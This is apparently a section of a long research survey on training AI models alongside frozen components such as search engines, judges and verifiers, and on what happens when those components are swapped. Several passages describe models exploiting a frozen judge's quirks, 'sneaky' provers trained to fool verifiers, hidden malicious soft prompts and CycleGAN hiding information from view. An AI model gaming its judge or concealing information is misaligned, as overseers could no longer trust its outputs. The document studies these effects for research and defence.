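A soft prompt may not transfer to another model even when each vector is replaced with the word whose own vector is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed why in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an added penalty that kept each vector close to a word in a text chosen beforehand. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

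On film reviews, accuracy averaged 91.9%, compared with 92.4% without the penalty. The nearest words had an average overlap score of 98% with the chosen text. Across the five tasks, the relative loss of accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.3%. A soft prompt can therefore classify reviews correctly even though its nearest words are instructions for an unrelated task.

This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word, while the model responds to the exact numbers. Replacing a vector with its nearest word discards the difference between them, which may contain what the prompt learned in training. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless-looking words. They designed their prompts to look unrelated to the task, but they say the nearest words of ordinary soft prompts also seem irrelevant. The effect was stronger in larger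 models.

### What can a learned input achieve?

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that there is a basic limit to what an input can make a frozen network do, though the image classifiers might suggest otherwise. Their argument concerns *attention*, the step in which a language model updates its representation of each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens.

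Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another. If a soft prompt attracts half of the total, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, but the ratio between them is still three to two. With α as the prompt's share, the new output is

α · (contribution of the prompt) + (1 − α) · (original output)

The prompt can push the layer's output in some direction and weaken the original output, but it can't make the layer attend relatively more to the second word. Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

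The ratios stay fixed only if the layer receives the same representations of the text. In a multi-layer network, changing one layer's output changes what the next layer receives, so later ratios can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) studied a related method that adds trained vectors inside the attention layers. The method changed attention patterns significantly but still performed badly, so the paper argues that fixed attention probably doesn't explain the poor results. Both findings could be right, because a prompt that takes a large share of the attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios within the text stay the same.

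*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under some assumptions, there are datasets that no soft prompt can make a given one-layer network memorize. But a survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), describes a later proof that a frozen network with suitable added vectors can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, though the proof needs more layers for longer sequences.

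*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class. Such a network has no learned skills for the prompt to bring out, so the prompt has to supply the whole function. The proof constructs the prompt by solving equations that involve the network's weights, so there is no reason to expect the same prompt to work with another random network. A closer approximation also requires more prompt vectors, larger ones or a wider network.

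These proofs show whether a suitable prompt exists, not whether ordinary training would find it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical account. It treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from its training and updates them on the evidence in its prompt. Suppose a predictor was trained only on coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time. A prompt full of heads can bring its prediction close to 70%, but no sequence of tosses can bring it to 90% without a change to the weights. A soft prompt needn't resemble real evidence, though, so it may be able to push an actual network outside these limits.

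### Vectors against a written description

Su and colleagues worked with two very different models and never moved vectors between them unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, moved vectors unchanged between two related models and compared the result with readable text. The researchers trained soft prompts to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, find objects in 20 sets of specialized images, such as aerial photographs and industrial scans, with ten training images per set. Each prompt contained one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers.

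Next, they turned each soft prompt into text. With the soft prompt active, they asked the model to describe the objects being detected in each training image, then had it condense the descriptions into one instruction. They gave both the original vectors and the instruction to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The scores below measure how accurately a model finds and labels objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

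| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B (used in training) | Qwen3.5-9B (replacement) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Names plus soft prompt | 14.7 | 10.7 or 11.6 |
| Written instruction | 12.5 | 9.3 |

The transferred vectors outperformed the text on 18 of the 20 image sets. The paper gives two averages for the vectors, one in each of two comparisons, and both are better than the text's. The text even scored slightly below the object names alone.

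The swap still removed most of what the vectors had gained. They added 3.9 points with the first model and 0.8 or 1.7 with the second. In the 0.8-point result, 13 sets improved by an average of 2.9 points and seven got worse by an average of 3.1. The text added 1.7 points with the first model and lost 0.6 with the second. That is a drop of 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 or 3.1 for the vectors, so being readable did little or nothing to preserve the text's gain. The vectors did better than the text with the second model mostly because they had gained more with the first.

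However, the text was a poor copy of the vectors. When the researchers asked the first model for descriptions without the soft prompt, the resulting instruction already scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added only 0.3 points to the text's score. The experiment therefore doesn't compare two equally good versions of the same knowledge. A fairer test would transfer text optimized for the first model. Prompts from DetPO, a text-search method that reached 12.5 with Qwen3-VL-8B, would be good candidates.

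The scores also come from single runs, and the researchers measured a spread of 20% to 28% between runs with different random starts. They chose where to insert each transferred soft prompt by looking at test scores, which inflated the average to 14.7, compared with 14.2 for a fixed position. The two models belong to the same family, so the vectors may have more in common with the second model's own representations than they would with those of a model from another family.

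### A search agent and the model that answers

In these experiments, the trained component could put any content into the frozen model's input. *QAgent* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) restricted that input much more. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as an agent that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25. A frozen model, the *generator*, then answered the question using the passages the agent had found, without seeing any of the agent's own writing.

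The researchers had noticed that early in a Search-R1 training run, the agent got better at both finding and using information, but later it improved mainly at using it. That skill doesn't help if another model writes the answer. In their reproduction, the Search-R1 agent answered 28.9% of questions correctly by itself. When an untrained 3-billion-parameter generator answered from the passages the agent found, it scored 24.6%, barely above the 23.9% from a single search with the original question.

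Jiang and colleagues therefore trained QAgent in two stages. In the first, the agent earned a reward for its own correct answers. In the second, it earned one point if the generator's answer contained the reference answer, and half a point if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the agent's transcript. The generator in this stage was the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they then replaced with the 7-billion-parameter version. The table shows average accuracy over five question sets.

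| Agent | With the 3B generator used in training | With the 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.8% | 27.0% |
| After the first stage | 26.6% | 29.8% |
| After both stages | 29.2% | 31.9% |

The second stage added 2.6 points with the generator used in training and 2.1 with the replacement, so most of its benefit carried over. Over both stages, the agent gained slightly more with the replacement (5.0 points versus 4.4). The higher scores in the right-hand column come mainly from the better generator, since the untrained agent also gained 2.1 points from the swap.

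For the second control described earlier, an agent trained with the replacement, Jiang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the 7-billion-parameter generator. Training was more stable, but the agent did worse overall than the one trained with the smaller generator. They suggest that passages a weak generator can answer from probably state the fact clearly, which would help any generator. So there is little sign that the agent became fitted to the generator it trained with.

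The swap was mild because both generators belong to the Qwen2.5 family. A generator from another developer would be a harder test, especially if it handles long or contradictory sets of passages differently.

### Does readable text explain good transfer?

QAgent's passages transferred much better than soft prompts did, perhaps because they are ordinary text. Words have roughly the same meaning for every model trained on the same language, whereas the meaning of a vector between two word embeddings depends on the particular model.

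But several cases from earlier sections involve readable text that worked much less well with a replacement. The table compares them with QAgent.

| What the trained model sends | Frozen model | What determines the reward | Result with a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | Answer generator | A reference answer | Most of the gain remained |
| Offers and arguments in English | Negotiating partner | The deal the partner accepts | The gain disappeared with people |
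| A rewritten document | Search ranker | The ranker's ordering | Most of the E5 agent's advantage disappeared |
| "Thought process:" | Judge | The judge's verdict | The trick still works on Llama 3 70B, much less on GPT-4o |

Readable text is evidently not enough. QAgent differs from the other three cases in two other ways. Its agent can only choose which passages the generator receives, so it cannot write a phrase that happens to trigger a quirk of the generator. Its reward also depends on a reference answer, as with the search agents discussed earlier. In the other three cases, the trained model writes freely and the frozen model's reaction determines the reward.

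These two features occur together in QAgent, so the comparison can't show which one matters more. The question rewriter that Buck and colleagues trained with BiDAF had only one of them, since it wrote freely but its reward came from reference answers. It still learned to begin almost every question with "What is name", which suggests that a reference answer doesn't stop a model from picking up odd wording.

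A model trained to write advice for a frozen model would be in the same position as the rewriter if its reward came from correct final answers. Its advice might be good, or it might contain phrases that work only on that one model. A paraphrase test could help distinguish these cases without a second frozen model. A separate program would reword each piece of advice while keeping its meaning, and the frozen model would receive the new version. If the score fell sharply, much of the benefit had come from the exact wording. If the score held up, the advice would be more likely to help a replacement model, though that model could still lack the skill to follow it.

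Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal every kind of fit. An orchestrator, a model trained to divide a job among several frozen models, might learn to send all mathematics to model A because A made the fewest mistakes during training. If a developer replaced A with a model that was weaker at mathematics and stronger at programming, the orchestrator's instructions could be clear and still go to the wrong model, because what it had learned about the models' strengths would be out of date. An orchestrator that read a current description of each model's strengths could adjust, if its training had varied those descriptions often enough for it to rely on them.

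## Can a better component make the whole system worse?

Developers usually replace a component because a new version does better on its own tests. But a model that learned to work around the old version's errors may do worse with the new one. Suppose a search engine scores each passage's relevance from 0 to 1, and every score is 0.2 too low. A model trained with this engine learns to rely on passages that score above 0.3, although the right cut-off would be 0.5 with correct scores. When the developer fixes the scores, the model keeps its old cut-off and starts relying on passages it should ignore.

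Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned about this kind of correction in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on the long-term costs of maintaining machine-learning systems at Google. They sum up part of the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the best way to use all the other inputs may shift too, so even retraining can change the model's behavior in unexpected places. Stacking models that correct each other's output can also create what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one of the models more accurate can make the whole system worse.

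Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old component until someone has fully checked the new one. The copy may go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money. They base their warnings on engineering experience and don't measure how often upgrades make the whole system worse.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

The drop in score in the invented two-engine example had two parts, and the effect of an upgrade from component A to component B can be split in the same way:

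change in score = gain after retraining − cost of misfit

The gain is how much better a model trained and tested with B performs than one trained and tested with A. The penalty is how much worse the A-trained model performs than the B-trained one when both use B.

If the gain from the better component is larger than the loss from mismatch, the upgrade helps even without retraining. For example, the search agent trained with BM25 gained 7 points from switching to exact E5. In the example with the corrected relevance scores, the loss is larger, but retraining would remove it. The harder case is when the upgrade makes the system worse even after retraining.

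Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied that case. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes one model better on its own test but makes a model that uses its output worse, even after that second model has been retrained. They divide the second model's error into three parts:

- Upstream error is what would remain even if the second model made the best possible use of the first model's output.
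- Approximation error is added if the second model is too simple to make the best use of that output.
- Estimation error is added if the second model has too little training data, or if its training works imperfectly.

An update can improve the first model while increasing any of these errors. For example, an image model might get better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A second model that uses those representations to tell dog breeds apart would then have less information about breed, which increases the upstream error. The approximation error can increase if the more accurate output has a more complicated pattern and the second model can only fit straight lines. The estimation error can increase if the second model could learn the pattern but has only six training examples.

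Improving one component can also make the system worse if its errors were cancelling out another component's. Suppose one model estimates the distance to the front of a car, another estimates the distance to the rear, and a third subtracts the two to get the car's length. In one photo, the true distances are 20 and 24 metres. Both models overestimate by 1.5 metres, so the length still comes out as 4 metres. If a developer makes the first model perfect, the third model gets 20 and 25.5 metres and calculates a length of 5.5 metres. Retraining the third model can't fully correct this if the remaining error varies from photo to photo.

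### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras mounted side by side each take a photo. A depth model estimates each point's *disparity*, which is how far the point shifts between the photos. Disparity is inversely proportional to distance, so nearby points shift the most. A simple program turns the disparities into a three-dimensional map, which separate detectors use to find cars and pedestrians.

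The old depth model was trained to minimize errors in distance, and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. The test also measured disparity error, which averaged 1.28 for the old model and 1.21 for the new one. Wu and colleagues then trained two kinds of detector with each depth model. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right.

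| Detector | Task | Old depth model | New depth model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Frustum PointNet | Cars | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Point-RCNN | Pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell, and all four fell when Wu and colleagues scored the same detectors on a bird's-eye view. Using the true disparities raised every score in the table by 19 points or more, so the detectors could benefit from better input, but they needed a different improvement from the one they got.

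For cars, the likely reason is that the new model was less accurate at longer distances, and most cars were relatively far away. The old model's average error was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that, while the new model's was about 1.2 at every distance. The new model still had a better overall average because most of the measured points were close.

This can't explain the pedestrian results, because the test only counted pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the noisier distant examples made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from training, the new depth model scored higher, by 34.2 to 30.5 with Point-RCNN and 46.1 to 44.1 with Frustum PointNet.

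Point-RCNN's score of 34.2 is still no better than the 34.4 it reached with the old depth model and all the training data. Only Frustum PointNet ended up scoring higher than before the upgrade. The drops of about a point for cars could be due to chance, since the tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Wu and colleagues suggest several fixes but don't test them. Developers could restrict a component's output, for instance by *calibrating* it so that predictions given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. They could also train the second model to cope with changes in its input. Where the software allows it, they could train the first model partly on the second one's errors, but a component with many users may get conflicting training signals.

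### Upgrades in systems built on language models

A similar failure can occur when a new language model uses notes written by an old one. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each summarize 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

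| Notes written by | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen is the better reader of the full history, answering 91% of questions correctly compared with Llama's 71%. Yet replacing Llama with Qwen while keeping Llama's notes would lower the score by 3.7 points. The reason isn't clear. Goyal and Ray emphasize a different comparison, in which Qwen scores 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own.

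Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so the quality of the notes mattered more than whether a model was reading its own. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%. The models averaged 42.4% with their own notes and 40.7% with the other model's. Neither model had been trained to read a particular model's notes, so this result doesn't show how large the misfit could be after such training.

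A component can also improve on average and still make new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that grade how relevant documents are, replacing each with a newer version and keeping the same prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. The figure was 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. With a different prompt it fell to 11.5%, but that prompt led to more new errors for most other model families. A search agent that had learned to rely on the old grades could start to fail where the new model makes these errors.

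Such errors are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code.

Prompts can also become fitted to a component's errors. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026), which studies chains of language-model steps, uses the term "linguistic co-adaptation" for later steps' reliance on an earlier step's phrasing. In one retail task, gpt-4o-mini tended to return item names instead of catalogue numbers, and the prompt for a later step had become adapted to this. According to the paper, replacing the planning step with an ideal version wouldn't fix this tendency and would change the phrasing that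 the later steps depended on. This explains one case, not how common the problem is.

A larger replacement isn't necessarily better either. *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced agents in a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Replacing one agent with any working substitute changed the success rate by only a few points. When more agents were replaced, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all performed about the same, and worse than Llama-3.1-8B.

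Search upgrades can also have a hidden downside. A *reranker* reorders the passages a search engine finds so that the most relevant come first. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that the irrelevant passages that remain after reranking are more likely to mislead the model that writes the answer. Largely the same passages misled different language models, so the problem looks more like a mismatch between the reranker's objective and the system's than a quirk of one trained model. The benefit of the useful passages may still outweigh the harm from the distracting ones. In *Agentic-R* (2026), a retriever trained for use by search agents beat the other retrievers with every agent tested. Because it was trained to find what the agents needed, such a mismatch is less likely.

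### Making the new component compatible with the old one

Developers can constrain a new component instead of adapting the model to it. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this for image search in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. An image search system stores a vector for every picture and compares the vectors of new pictures with the stored ones. When developers upgrade the model that produces the vectors, they normally have to recompute every stored vector, because vectors from the old and new models can't be compared directly.

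Shen's method trains the new model to produce vectors that work with the old ones. As *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2022) explains, it does this by using the old model's classifier, the part that turned a vector into a category such as a person's identity. In simplified form, the new model minimizes

error with its new classifier + λ · error with the old classifier

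where λ sets the importance of compatibility. If the old classifier can still recognize a person from the new vector, that vector is probably close to the person's old ones. Shen and colleagues report that on face recognition this made the vectors compatible without a loss of accuracy. However, the 2022 paper says that such methods depend heavily on the old training data or categories.

Compatible vectors let a new engine use the old index, but a search agent's learned habits may still fail because the new engine might rank passages differently. Requiring compatibility could also preserve some of the old engine's errors, which would help an agent that depends on them but limit how much the engine can improve.

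It takes less work to translate between the old and new vectors after training. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trained a small adapter that converts the new model's queries into the old model's format, so the old index can stay in use. The adapter kept 95% to 99% of the recall that the new model would get with a rebuilt index.

That loss may be as large as the gain from the upgrade. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that the adapter has to beat the old model, since otherwise the developer would do better not to upgrade. In one of their tests, the old model placed 83.4% of relevant passages in the top ten and the new one placed 88.1%. An adapter would need to keep 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model, but the best of five types kept 64%.

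Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model for only one pair, two models from the Qwen family, and recovered 11% of the difference between them. In a test on code, an adapter kept 99% of the new model's recall, within Vejendla's range, but was still 1.2 points worse than the old model because the two models were almost equally good.

Zhao and colleagues had better results when the old index picked 50 candidates for each query and the new model reordered them. For the first pair of models, recall came within about 0.2 points of a full upgrade after recomputing 26% of the collection. But each query takes longer because the new model has to process the candidates, and the developer still has to recompute everything before retiring the old index.

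Mixing old and new vectors without any such method loses much of the upgrade's benefit. Goyal and Ray tested this with two versions of one embedding model. Answers were right 42.6% of the time with an index of old vectors, 54.5% with an index of new ones, and 47.5% with one that mixed them equally. The mixed index therefore missed nearly 60% of the possible gain. Both versions produce vectors of the same length, so the software gave no error.

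### Keeping queries fluent

Another approach is to restrict the model to ordinary questions, which give it fewer ways to exploit one component's quirks than arbitrary strings of words do. Chen, Yu and Wang (2021) tried this in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, using BiDAF, the same fixed reader that Buck and colleagues had used.

They first trained the older rewriter with different methods, including a penalty for repeated words and an extra reward for fluency. The penalty did not stop the repetition. The fluency reward, combined with a changed training method, brought the rewriter close to its usual score with BiDAF, but some of its questions were still long and garbled.

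Chen and colleagues got better results with a different starting model, T5, a general text model that they trained on paraphrases and on pairs of badly and well written questions before reinforcement learning. The older rewriter turned the clue "2000 film jackie chan old west could funnier?" into "What is is 2000 is is chan jackie chan old west might funnier name?" The new one only added "Is" at the beginning and changed some capitals. BiDAF answered both rewrites correctly.

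The new rewriter was only slightly less accurate than the older one, with an F1 score of about 0.37 on the validation questions compared with 0.38, and it learned almost three times as fast. Its questions were more fluent than the older rewriter's, but still far from normal English. Another model rated their fluency at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the original clues and 0.50 for real queries from a company's records. Reinforcement learning made both rewriters less fluent, and training the new one for too long brought back the repetition.

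In a second experiment, more fluent input also made a system worse. A fixed classifier correctly identified the intent behind the company's customer queries 60.1% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the T5 rewriter's rephrasing lowered accuracy to 58.8%. The classifier had been trained on the original, messy queries, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewriter sometimes lost the customer's meaning. After the rewriter was trained with the fixed classifier, accuracy rose to 62.1%, but the rewritten queries were somewhat less fluent.

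They left replacing BiDAF to future work, so it isn't known whether the more fluent questions would transfer better. The conversation rewriter that Wu, Luan and colleagues trained offers some indirect evidence that they would, since imitating human wording a little helped it on unfamiliar conversations.

### Varying the component during training

Engineers met the same problem in hardware long before language models. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The algorithm proposed ways of connecting 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, tested each design on the real chip, and produced new designs from the ones that worked best. The chip itself was the fixed component.

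The resulting circuit worked without a clock, which digital circuits normally use to synchronize their parts. It also depended on some cells with no wired path to the output, apparently through physical effects that a normal circuit diagram doesn't show. When Thompson loaded the same design onto another part of the chip, it worked less well. The two areas had the same specifications, but the design relied on physical details of the area where it had evolved.

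Thompson and Layzell addressed this problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) by testing each candidate design on several chips under different conditions, such as different temperatures. A design that depended on one chip's peculiarities would score badly on the others. Training a model across many harnesses similarly discourages it from depending on the peculiarities of any one harness.

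Simulating the search engine is one way to get such variety. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trains a language model to act as a search engine that can return either useful or noisy documents. A search agent trains with this simulated engine, which gives it harder results as training goes on. The paper reports that its agents outperform agents trained with real search. The simulator avoids the fees of a commercial search service, but it needs GPU servers.

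Starting with easier results probably matters, because Jin and colleagues found that agents soon stop searching if they get only useless passages. Varying the quality of the results may teach an agent to check what it reads and search again when necessary. But all the documents come from one simulator, so the agent could adapt to that simulator's writing style or typical mistakes. Swap tests with several real search engines would measure this.

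## Does fixing a component keep the system modular?

A system is *modular* if people can develop, test and replace its parts separately. Modularity is useful for safety because it lets an operator remove a bad part. For example, if someone plants false pages in a search engine's index, the operator may need to switch engines the same day. If the system would perform much worse with a different engine, the operator has a reason to wait.

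In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected very capable AI to be a growing collection of separate services, each doing a limited task such as translation or engineering design. One service would be developing new services. Many earlier discussions had instead assumed a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler called his model Comprehensive AI Services, and argued that the collection could eventually provide every useful ability that a single general agent could.

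In his account, developers can test a separate service alone, reuse it in other systems and restrict the information it receives. A component that predicts what people would approve of is easier to test by itself than inside an agent with its own goals, because such an agent might have a reason to deceive its testers. Independent systems can also compete and check each other's work for errors.

A search agent, its search engine and its judge look like three such services, but an agent trained using the other two can come to depend on their specific behavior, even though nobody has changed them. Drexler discusses the related danger that training a whole system for its final result could leave it without identifiable parts that developers can train and test separately. He was thinking of one large black box rather than a trained model surrounded by fixed tools.

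### Objections to the services model

Drexler mentions the criticism that separate systems could cost more to develop. He answers that engineers already build complex products by combining parts. A self-driving car with a voice interface needs vision, planning and speech recognition, and other products can use each of these. He also expected separately trained skills to be more robust. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child run after a ball, while a general model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds.

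Since 2019, AI development has partly moved towards single, general models. One language model can now hold a conversation, write software and analyse documents, which weakens the case for assembling broad ability from narrow parts. However, these models still call separate search engines and code interpreters.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) treats Drexler's ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions. Its author had discussed the model with him several times.

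Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he accepts that people could use the services to build such agents. For example, someone might connect a system to the internet and train it to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It could profit from manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also warns that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and calls for more research on how to avoid this.

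### What does freezing preserve?

A frozen search engine handles a query the same way whoever sends it, so training one agent doesn't force the engine's other users to repeat their tests. The main exception is a component that works on data the model can change. In the ranking contests described earlier, the ranker stayed fixed, but the trained agents rewrote the pages it ranked. On a public search engine, this would change the results for everyone.

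Freezing also keeps earlier inspections valid. A developer who has reviewed an interpreter's code can compare the files before and after training to confirm that nothing changed. Inspection is less informative for a neural network, because even with unchanged weights it can behave unexpectedly on unusual inputs, as happened with the square-counting image classifiers.

The third benefit is a more readable interface. A model can't develop a private code with a frozen component, so people who read the logs are more likely to understand them. But this is only a tendency, as the garbled quiz questions written for BiDAF showed. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found something similar in mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They trained a language model on grade-school problems, using a fixed program that checked only whether the answer was right. The model's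 accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The program ignored the reasoning, so the reward gave the model no incentive to keep it readable.

Finally, freezing makes it easier to go back. If the newly trained model behaves badly, the developer can restore the old one and use it with the same component. If both had changed, the developer would have to restore both, and other users might already depend on the component's new version. (Going back may still be impossible if another company runs the component and has retired the old version.)

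These benefits concern the component and don't limit how much the model depends on it. Other programs may still be able to use a file editor exactly as before, while a model trained with it does badly with any other editor. The model has then lost some of its independence, even though the editor is still a reusable module.

### The argument from shifted inputs

Even a component that hasn't changed may need new tests after a model has trained with it. The argument has three premises:

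1. The component's tests cover only certain inputs.
2. A model trained for the system's result chooses its own inputs, which may differ from those in the tests.
3. The component may behave differently on the inputs the model chooses.

If all three hold, the test results may no longer describe the component as the system uses it.

Suppose a component fails on 10 of 10,000 test inputs, or 0.1%. Let t(x) be the share of tests that use input x, q(x) the share of the model's calls that use it, and f(x) the probability that the component fails on it. If no input is more than K times as common among the model's calls as in the tests, then

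failure rate in use = Σ q(x) · f(x) ≤ K · Σ t(x) · f(x) = K · failure rate in tests

With K at 20, the failure rate in use could be as high as 2%. If the model sends inputs that never occur in the tests, no value of K works and the tests set no limit on the failure rate. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain "densey", the word the question rewriter made up. Similarly, a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still accept a lone "{", as one did in the experiments described earlier.

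The first premise fails for some simple components. Developers can test every input if there are only a few hundred, and they may be able to prove that a small program works correctly on every possible input. Neither is realistic for a search engine or a large neural network, but developers can still test these much more broadly than usual, especially if they search for inputs that cause failures.

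The second premise depends partly on the interface, since an agent that can only pass on existing passages, like QAgent, can't invent strange inputs. Training can also keep the inputs close to normal, as it did for the conversation rewriter when it included a little imitation of human wording. Developers can measure the shift by comparing the model's logged calls with the test inputs.

The reward mostly determines whether the shift does harm. When the reward comes from a reference answer, training tends to favour queries that work, so a search engine may fail less often than it did in tests. But when a judge sets the reward, training can favour outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly. The argument is therefore much stronger for components that determine the reward than for ordinary tools.

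For ordinary tools, the remaining danger is a failure that doesn't affect the reward. For example, a search query might find the right page but reveal a user's medical history to the search company. Training wouldn't discourage such queries unless the developer added a penalty.

Even if all the premises hold, a developer can test the component again on inputs that the trained model sends. If 300 randomly chosen calls contain no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Because the component is frozen, these results stay valid as long as the model and its tasks don't change. But someone has to decide whether the component responded correctly to each call, which is hard for the complex answers that developers use judges to assess. The tests are also less modular, since each newly trained model needs its own.

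New human users can also shift a component's inputs, so the problem isn't unique to training. But during reinforcement learning a model makes thousands of small adjustments towards whatever scores best, which people don't usually do.

### Checkers prepared for a trained opponent

A frozen judge may be safer if its developers prepare it for a model that will try to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with pairs of small neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A *verifier* had to answer a yes-or-no question, and a *prover* sent it a message. In one task, the question was whether a 10-by-10 grid of squares contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could process only part of the grid, and the prover's message indicated where to look.

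Some pairs trained cooperatively, with the prover always arguing for the right answer. In the other pairs, the prover was trained to get a "yes" from the verifier whatever the truth was, which made it helpful when the right answer was yes and deceptive when it was no. Anil and colleagues then froze each verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further against it and by searching directly for messages that would make it output "yes".

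Every verifier still accepted all the true cases. Verifiers trained with a deceptive prover rejected at least 99% of the false ones, while those trained cooperatively rejected none. (The paper's tables label this score "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of zero. The numbers make sense as specificity, the share of false cases rejected, a term the paper also uses.) The cooperative verifiers had only received honest messages, so their earlier success didn't show whether they could detect dishonest ones.

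Anil and colleagues also proved that the order of decisions matters. Under their assumptions, the game leads to reliable checking if the verifier chooses its strategy first and accounts for the prover's best response. If the prover goes first, its best option is to send messages that carry no information. Training a model against a frozen judge follows the right order, since the judge is fixed first. But developers usually choose a judge for its accuracy on ordinary answers, without working out how a model trained against it would respond.

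Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained a small verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, and kept it fixed while training a larger prover in two roles. The prover received the highest reward in its helpful role for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

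Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against the verifiers. The attackers needed more training steps to find an exploit in verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier's original training used about a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attacker after the first round found an exploit within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4, counting from zero. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The reason is unclear, but a prover very similar to the verifier may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

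After training, people could still judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as before, and the prover had become considerably more accurate. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax".

Both teams needed questions with known answers to train their verifiers. Their attacks were limited, and Kirchner and colleagues describe theirs as far from complete. The results show that developers can make a verifier much harder to exploit before freezing it, at least on problems like these, but some exploits may remain.

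### When both parts train together

A component that trains at the same time as the model can become easier to exploit. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found an early example in image translation. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. The maps have to look realistic, and the second network has to recover the original photographs from them.

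The second network could recover the photograph from the map only because the first network had hidden details there, in variations too faint to see. A real map leaves out most of those details. In one case, the second network correctly restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that looked solid grey on the map. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the recovered photograph, and so did ordinary JPEG compression.

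Chu and colleagues also looked for small changes to a map that would make the second network produce a chosen photograph. The changes needed got smaller as training went on, so the second network was becoming easier to steer. A frozen network can have such weaknesses too, and a model trained with it might find them, but the frozen network can't develop new ones to suit the model.

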